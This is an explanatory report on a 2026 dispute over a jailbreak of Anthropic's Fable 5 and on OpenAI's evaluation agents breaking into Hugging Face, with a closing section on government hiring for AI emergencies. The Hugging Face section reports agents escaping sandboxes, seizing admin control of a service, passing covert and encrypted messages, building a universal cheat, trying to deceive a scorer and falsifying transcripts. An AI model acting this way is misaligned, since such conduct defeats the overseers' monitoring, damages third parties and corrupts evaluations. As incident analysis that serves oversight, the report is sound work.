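Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said the model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. It instead offered access through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports roughly 200 partners, including Apple, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation. By then, Mythos had found 271 previously unknown flaws in a version of the Firefox browser and a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

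On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. In April Anthropic had chosen to withhold a model from the public, whereas in June the company and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards on a public model were good enough. These were different issues, though some commentary merges the April and June models.

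Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told the government. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat.

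Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night and learned that cutting off everyone was the goal.

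On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to involve help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this overblocking a safety margin.

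Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked but that falls within the safety margin and is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It called Amazon's finding potentially narrow and non-universal, and by the end of June was calling it minor.

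The difference between a narrow jailbreak and a universal one matters because a real intrusion involves many kinds of work. A jailbreak that helps with only one kind leaves the attacker to do the rest by hand or with another tool. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the attacker most of what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who mistook a narrow jailbreak for a universal one would greatly overestimate the danger, though the opposite mistake could do much more harm.

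A person judging the risk also has to know whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no help that they couldn't already get from other models.

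Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outside experts agreed with it. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. She wrote that the finding "should never have triggered an export control". Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said he had reviewed the underlying research and agreed with Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed a letter against the controls. Most of them had presumably not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about this jailbreak.

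There is still a reasonable case for the officials' concern. Amazon found a gap within days of the release, even though Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak can be a sign that worse ones exist, and Anthropic expects that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. This argument supports more testing and closer monitoring, but it is harder to see how it supports a 90-minute deadline, since the argument applied just as much on the day of the release.

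The industry had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity that either side could appeal to. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two criteria. Scoring the first one properly requires a person or team with expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, because it depends on what hackers can already do and what rival models can do with good prompting.

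### Who in government assessed the jailbreak

Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were among the senior officials who met to decide on a response, according to a Politico report relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Lutnick then imposed the controls at President Trump's direction. Bessent had been one of the first officials to warn about Mythos, but the Treasury, his department, had very limited involvement in AI policy six months earlier, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

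The government did have specialists. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI Security Center and one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and reportedly works with the NSA on evaluations. Both took part in the technical talks, along with the White House science office, Cairncross's office and the Treasury's chief information officer. But Cairncross's office has only a few dozen staff and had just lost some who worked on AI, and *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes government AI teams such as CAISI as typically small and overextended.

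It is less clear when anyone asked the specialists. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed to be addressed. The official didn't say whether this was before the order, and the government doesn't seem to have published the results. There was probably time for a basic check. Anthropic had already said in its Friday night statement that it had compared the jailbreak with what other models could do, and anyone with access to those models could have repeated the comparison.

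The specialists had more influence afterwards. The same official said that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have believed this and still asked for more changes, because strong safeguards can have a gap. But it might not have recommended shutting the models down.

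### What each side thought the other had misunderstood

Amodei told officials that the jailbreak was narrow and that their concerns came from a misunderstanding. Anthropic also told them that other models could do the same things. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials were not persuaded and still believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They had therefore heard the main technical argument before the order, but from the company whose product was at stake.

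Officials complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. According to The Decoder, this accusation shows that the officials lacked knowledge themselves, since people who work closely with AI models know that all of them can be jailbroken. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* puts more of the blame on Anthropic for promoting its safeguards so heavily that an inevitable jailbreak surprised the government.

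Both could be right. An AI specialist calls safeguards strong if they are slow and expensive to defeat. An official might easily take the same word as a promise that nobody would defeat the safeguards. Anthropic had said otherwise when it released Fable 5, but a translator could have made sure the officials understood this before the first jailbreak appeared.

A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". The source was complaining that Anthropic didn't appreciate the administration's ideology. Someone who knew both AI and hacking would not necessarily have appreciated it any better.

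The role of Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown is better evidence. A source told Axios that his technical expertise let him go through how models behave under stress, line by line, with government specialists. In *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*, Thubron cites a Wired report that relations improved once Brown and Sarah Heck, the company's policy chief, led the talks. Working groups also discussed what evidence would reassure the government.

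However, the person Wired quoted praised Brown mainly for being easier to deal with than Amodei, and an Axios source denied that anyone had replaced Amodei. The specialists Brown was talking to already knew a lot about the subject. Even if he shortened the dispute, that wouldn't show that a lack of people like him caused it.

Distrust was probably a more important cause. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post report, describes an earlier argument about who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations from Anthropic, which later disclosed that about 50 more had access. Officials said that Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld that company's name.

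According to one official, people at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were already pushing for export controls at that point. The NSA employs many people who understand hacking, so ignorance of cyber operations is unlikely to explain its position, although its leaders may not have consulted those experts.

### Missing procedures, unclear law and blocked information

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) blames the way government and industry were set up to deal with each other. Hersman is a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI and used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. She argues that complicated law, obstacles to sharing information and a lack of standard processes turned the episode into a "pickup game", in which the participants made up the rules as they went along.

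The evidence on procedure supports her. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to work out which models should receive extra scrutiny. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Officials accused the company of failing to honour the order, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. It is hard to say what honouring the order would have involved, because the new process was still unfinished. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI, which was waiting to release GPT-5.6, objected to the government deciding case by case.

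Export control law was also a poor fit. Commerce had mostly used export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, and TechSpot reports that this was the first time the government had applied them to an AI model. The order restricted only foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The order addressed the stated danger only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans and had to shut out everyone.

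Both sides lacked information. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this suspicion with the company.

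Officials may have had another reason for alarm. Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No government agency has confirmed this, and it isn't certain from TechSpot's two articles on the claim which Mythos model he meant. If the claim is true, officials had a reason to fear the underlying model that wasn't in Amazon's paper, so an outside expert in both AI and cybersecurity could have read the whole paper and still not known why they were so worried.

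Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, had described this problem in March, after an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she writes that AI companies don't understand classified threat intelligence, while the government lacks the companies' knowledge of how AI fails. She attributes this partly to scarce expertise, but anyone explaining each side to the other would also need a security clearance and the trust of both.

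Hersman's explanation therefore fits the June events better than a simple shortage of experts does. CAISI and the NSA together had much of the relevant knowledge, but no settled procedure existed for getting their assessment to senior officials before a decision. A trusted adviser with dual-domain expertise might have compensated by insisting on a comparison with other models, though nobody knows whether the officials would have listened.

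### Why a similar moment in biology could be harder

Hersman and the non-profit SecureBio both expect a similar dispute over an AI model's biological abilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and carry out the attack itself. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the laboratory work. The danger is therefore likely to grow gradually as models give people more help, and policymakers could disagree about what counts as dangerous and when that point has been reached.

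The comparison that undermined the case against Fable 5 would also take much longer in biology. Anthropic could show other models the same software flaws and check whether the code they wrote worked. A biologist could compare several models' answers in a few days, but finding out whether those answers help people in a laboratory might take a trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues.

Hersman notes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, so defenders know a lot about what attackers want and where they get stuck. Biological attacks, by contrast, are rare, and much of what governments know about them is highly classified. An AI company may not be able to tell whether a user's odd series of questions resembles a real weapons programme, because it has never seen one.

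Companies and government also have no established channel for sharing such information. Cybersecurity has organisations for this, at least for unclassified material. Hersman says that in biology, export control and nonproliferation laws can make a company liable for passing on weapons-related findings, so its lawyers may think it safer to say nothing. Companies that share information with one another also risk breaking competition law.

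Horizon mentions the objection that biology may not have a moment like this, because laboratory work will make sudden jumps in capability less likely than in hacking. If so, officials might have weeks instead of hours to assess a new model. But a slower path to harm gives them more time only if they notice that someone has started on it. SecureBio accepts that the physical steps matter, but adds that biological agents can replicate and spread, so a mistake could do far more damage than a software flaw.

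Different agencies would probably take the lead. Horizon expects offices that have handled biological incidents to become more prominent. It also notes that three national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have both classified facilities and expertise in biological and other weapons. The people who gained experience in the Fable dispute might therefore not work in the offices that take the lead.

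### The proposed remedies and their staff

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and companies would combine intelligence about attackers with what the companies see inside their models. She would start with biological risks. Her essay cites similar ideas from three think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for collecting information on AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with AI developers, and the Center for a New American Security wants the government to share more information with the industry.

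SecureBio proposes "biosecurity assurance infrastructure" made up of independent testers with proper access to models, standard tests of biological ability, and a national system to keep the most advanced abilities from unverified users. Anthropic's severity scale is a more limited remedy. None of these proposals includes staff numbers, so the staffing needs in the table are partly inferred from the work involved.

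| Proposal | Main work | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Combining intelligence with company reports, testing models in classified facilities, warning of threats | Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and AI testers with clearances, staff on loan from companies, lawyers |
| Biosecurity assurance infrastructure | Designing and running standard tests, controlling access to advanced abilities | Biologists and AI testers outside government, people to verify users |
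| Shared severity scale for jailbreaks | Scoring new jailbreaks and deciding how fast to respond | Security researchers who know AI models, staff to monitor reports around the clock |

The fusion centre would have the hardest time recruiting. Its analysts would have to connect a company's technical findings with secret intelligence, so it would need translators who also hold high-level clearances. Hersman expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens. She suggests a permanent core of experts, one-time briefings for others, and "tear line" reports, which leave out the most sensitive material so that more people can read them. Whoever writes these reports has to know what an AI engineer needs to improve a safeguard and which details would reveal too much. Companies could lend staff and share the cost, which would help with pay but not with clearances.

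SecureBio's plan could draw on more people, because most of the testing would not require secret information. Experts would design the tests in advance, and less specialised staff could then run them on each new model, much as the engineers at Oak Ridge applied Feynman's rules. Such tests may miss dangers that nobody anticipated. SecureBio stands to gain from the policy because it designs tests of this kind, though it also has more experience of the work than most.

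Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers before it releases models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. This is probably the quickest way to get AI and security specialists working together, and it would not require anyone to master a second field. The government would still need enough expertise of its own to check what the company's staff told it.

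Neither the fusion centre nor SecureBio's infrastructure would settle who may order a model offline, a decision SecureBio leaves to policymakers. Hersman wants a firewall to stop the government from punishing companies based on the information they share, which should make companies more willing to report problems. But if a company reported a jailbreak as serious as officials feared in June, the government would want to act on it, so the centre's rules would have to distinguish an emergency restriction from a punishment.

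## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a month after the dispute over Fable 5, AI agents (models that use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test their hacking ability, and had not told them to attack anything outside the test. The two companies then had to explain the attack.

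The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a flag, as in the puzzles that AISI once used. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

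### The warnings and the discovery

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In May, agents had begun leaving one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access around the end of May.

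On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, heavy traffic from agents brought the service down, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but by the next day the agents had a new message board.

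| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack and attributed it to an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received a new alert, traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests |
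| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Found that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published their reports |

Hugging Face knew within days that the attacker was an AI system, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company did not know which model it was. Nobody identified the attacker as a system under evaluation until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after the disclosure.

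OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The discovery came from routine security work, and matching the credentials took no special knowledge of AI.

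Expertise in both AI and security might have helped more in June. Signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test, so a security responder could easily dismiss them. An AI researcher would probably have found the cooperation between separate agents stranger, but might not have known what the agents could reach through the shared service. Someone who understood both fields could have seen that the test was no longer contained.

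But OpenAI's staff had noticed the main facts, and its procedures did not lead to a decision to stop. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. It is now setting rules on which behaviour staff must report to senior colleagues and who can halt a test. Staff who can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

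### Reconstructing the break-in

After an attack, security responders work out what the intruder reached, what it took or changed, and how to keep it from coming back. Hugging Face's forensic account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these actions from logs on an outside system the agents had used, then compared them with records from its own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, and Hugging Face used AI models to decipher most of the encrypted ones.

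Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that the agents had run commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private collections of code. The companies learned from these findings which credentials to replace, which systems to rebuild and whom to warn.

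Logs also give some evidence of intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. He referred to a single agent, but OpenAI's internal records showed that hundreds had taken part. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, but not the discussions in which they had planned it.

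SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI's involvement "doesn't change the fix". It recommends giving each account as little access as possible, using credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring automated accounts. This is good advice for Hugging Face, which has to keep out intruders whatever their motives, but OpenAI also had to find out why its own models had attacked another company.

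### Reading the agents' messages and reasoning

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to answer this question for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their main evidence was the message board, where about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

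Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be solved with the specified flaw. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. It let them calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

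The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the software that marks each attempt, would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So instead of submitting these flags, they spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

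The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents were trying to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

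These percentages are rough, because the two motives are hard to separate and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. An agent might want another agent's record either for the answer or for clues about how the scorer had judged it. The agents could already calculate the flags, and many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution, which is stronger evidence than the percentages that they weren't simply searching for answers.

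The transcripts also showed that some agents ran experiments to help others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own attempts. This contradicted the natural assumption that each agent would pursue only its own score. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, though one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

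### How the diagnosis changes the remedy

Early accounts described the incident as theft. The Decoder, for example, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. If it was theft, the obvious response is to protect the answers better, but METR's finding is a reason to pay more attention to the test and the models' training.

| | Treated as theft | Treated as a fault of training and test design |
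|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Valuable answers were within reach | Agents had impossible tasks and had learned to get round obstacles |
| Main remedies | Hide the answers, replace exposed credentials, strengthen barriers | Remove impossible tasks, stop rewarding cheating, watch for unauthorised cooperation |
| Evidence that it worked | Agents cannot reach the answers | Agents give up or report a problem when a task can't be done |
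| Danger if this is the only response | Agents look for another way to cheat | A model that still misbehaves finds a weak barrier |

Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented this attack, but better protection for the answers probably would not have, since the agents already had a way to produce them. Telling the agents truthfully how OpenAI would score them could also have removed their reason to investigate the scorer, though they might then have submitted the false solutions and given OpenAI a misleading result. Stronger barriers are useful under either diagnosis.

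OpenAI's figures support the idea that the test contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work longer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI found unsolved. Their estimate may be too high, or models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

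The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's review of earlier runs. In one, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one training run behind the research model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment became more common as training went on. OpenAI also thinks teaching models to cooperate through an approved tool led them to improvise other ways of communicating.

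OpenAI is therefore changing its training as well as its security. It plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently, test how agents respond to messages from unverified sources, and monitor their reasoning during training and evaluation. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its public products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests the test conditions strongly affected the models' behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the claim.

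The diagnosis also affects what outsiders should do. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face informed law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of intent doesn't settle who should pay for the damage, but police are poorly placed to find out whether a company rewarded the wrong behaviour in training.

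### The investigators and their access

The METR report names its investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, but doesn't describe their training or any experience in cybersecurity. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour and relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't name its investigators, though it mentions help from the security company CrowdStrike. The reports therefore don't show whether anyone involved had expertise in both AI and cybersecurity.

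OpenAI says that recognising and responding to such behaviour can require several specialist teams, including alignment (making models behave as intended), safety and security. The work was divided roughly this way: security staff reconstructed the intrusion and AI researchers studied the reasoning. But some questions required both kinds of expertise. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries because agents had found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. An AI researcher has to know how an intruder can falsify such a transcript in order to read it correctly.

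Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they ended up spending six days there. On the first visit they received about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. They received the full set for the third visit, and only then learned that agents had successfully falsified some entries. A report written after the planned two days would have missed this. More time and access probably helped more here than another expert would have. Outside testers of new models have also complained of too little time and access.

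The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI's own infrastructure had also come under attack after 13 July, but the agreed scope excluded this, along with how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's remedies. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations to cover both the motives and how training produced them. This one covered only the motives, so any explanation of how training produced them depends mainly on OpenAI.

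OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the METR report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgments during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

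The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI first had to switch off filters that interfered with the work. The model once missed a large amount of data and sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could but cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

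### Where the reports disagree

The METR and OpenAI reports appeared on the same day but differ about the agents' main motive. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, give a more convincing account of the motive because they explain why agents that already had the flags kept going, whereas OpenAI gives no comparable count of motives. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that a later correction, apparently to Hugging Face's account, also softened the claim that the agents were seeking the answers.

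The two reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they think a scorer that checked the agents' methods would probably have used transcripts like these. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate, reliable log, but neither report explains this. This matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on automated monitors, and a monitor that reads a false record could miss the next attack.

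## Staffing the US government for an AI emergency

After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research could send investigators to OpenAI as soon as they agreed on terms with the company. A US agency that wanted those investigators on its staff would have had to go through its hiring process and probably wait for security clearances. The government can therefore lack people with expertise in both AI and a risk domain during an emergency, even when such people live and work in the United States.

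*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and its partners, calls dual-domain experts rare. It recommends that the government borrow many of them for short periods instead of employing them all permanently. The government could not match company pay for hundreds of specialists, and experts who stay in their usual jobs keep up with the newest models. But borrowing works only if an agency can get the experts quickly.

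### Why it takes so long

Agencies normally have to advertise a job and rank the applicants. Some hiring routes skip these steps, but LawAI found that they still usually take three to six months. The White House imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and the model was back on sale by 1 July. If the White House had started hiring an outside expert the day it imposed the controls, that person would probably have arrived between mid-September and mid-December.

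Security clearances can take even longer, because investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. People who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it. Agencies can grant interim clearances to let people start sooner, but some agencies then restrict the newcomers' work so tightly that they are of little use.

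Agencies often reject applicants who have used illegal drugs in the past year. This includes marijuana, even in states that have legalised it. Several experts told LawAI that the rule excludes or discourages good candidates, especially in Silicon Valley.

Security clearances were still delaying recruitment in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that in September about 250 prospective recruits to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were waiting for clearance. The posts were empty even though CISA had already found candidates for them.

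Agencies can sometimes give noncitizens limited access to secret information, though not a clearance. In 2022, noncitizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded by US institutions. Some will have since left the country or become citizens, so the figure is only a rough guide to who is eligible now.

Experts who own shares in AI companies face another obstacle. Federal criminal law bars government employees from taking a substantial personal part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. In the Fable dispute, an engineer with Anthropic shares would have gained from a finding that the jailbreak was harmless. The rule is sensible, but it makes the people who know a company's models best the hardest for the government to use in an emergency involving those models.

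Agencies can relax some conflict-of-interest rules by making someone a "special government employee", a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. These employees can keep their outside salary, but without a waiver they are still subject to the criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own finances. They could sell their shares, but few people would give up a large holding for a few weeks of public service.

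Some restrictions continue after the person leaves government. Former employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, such as a research programme. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers interpret this more strictly, and tell staff that they can't work on the same matter at all after returning to the university. An AI researcher could reasonably worry that advising for two weeks would rule out years of later work.

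Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while the 2025 limit for a temporary government expert was an annual rate of about $163,000. This gap matters less for short appointments, because someone who keeps a company salary while serving for a fortnight loses little or nothing. Permanent jobs are much harder to fill, though some people accept lower pay. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the US Tech Force, a government recruitment programme, hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year. It is unclear how many have experience in AI security.

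Agencies may also fail to recognise a good candidate. LawAI notes that government recruiters tend to look for advanced degrees and long résumés, while some capable AI safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree. Recruiters also have to distinguish between skills that look alike on a résumé, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and defending it against attack. The outside judges in Collins's physics test also had trouble telling similar skills apart.

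### What the three hiring routes forbid

LawAI identified three routes as the most promising for bringing in experts quickly. Each has a restriction that could exclude someone the government needs.

| Route | Who can use it | What it forbids | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Hiring from companies or hiring independent researchers | The agency, the lender or both |
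| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Doing regular employees' work or covering staff shortages | The agency, unless the expert waives pay |
| Schedule A, "critical hiring need" | Anyone | Working more than 60 days in any 12 months | The agency |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow people from other organisations. METR and Redwood Research could probably lend staff this way, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind could not, because the law excludes for-profit companies. LawAI was unsure whether OpenAI could, because OpenAI has both non-profit and for-profit parts.

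An organization that lends an expert to the government can keep paying the expert's salary, so the loan may cost the government very little. The lender can also end the loan at any time. A university or research group is most likely to do so during a crisis, when it needs its experts too.

Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants, but not to add staff for a team's ordinary work. CAISI's employees already test models, so appointing a consultant to do more of the same might break this rule. An agency with no AI testers could therefore find these appointments easier to use than one that has some but needs more.

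Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal hiring. The exception for critical needs is the closest fit for an emergency, and LawAI thinks an agency might be able to use it within days or a couple of weeks. The first appointment lasts up to 30 days, and the agency can extend it once by another 30. One appointment would have covered the Fable dispute, which lasted less than three weeks, but only if the expert already had a clearance.

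Other parts of Schedule A have different limits, including one that allows university teachers to work up to 130 days a year. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, can also create a new exception without waiting for Congress, though it has little freedom to raise pay.

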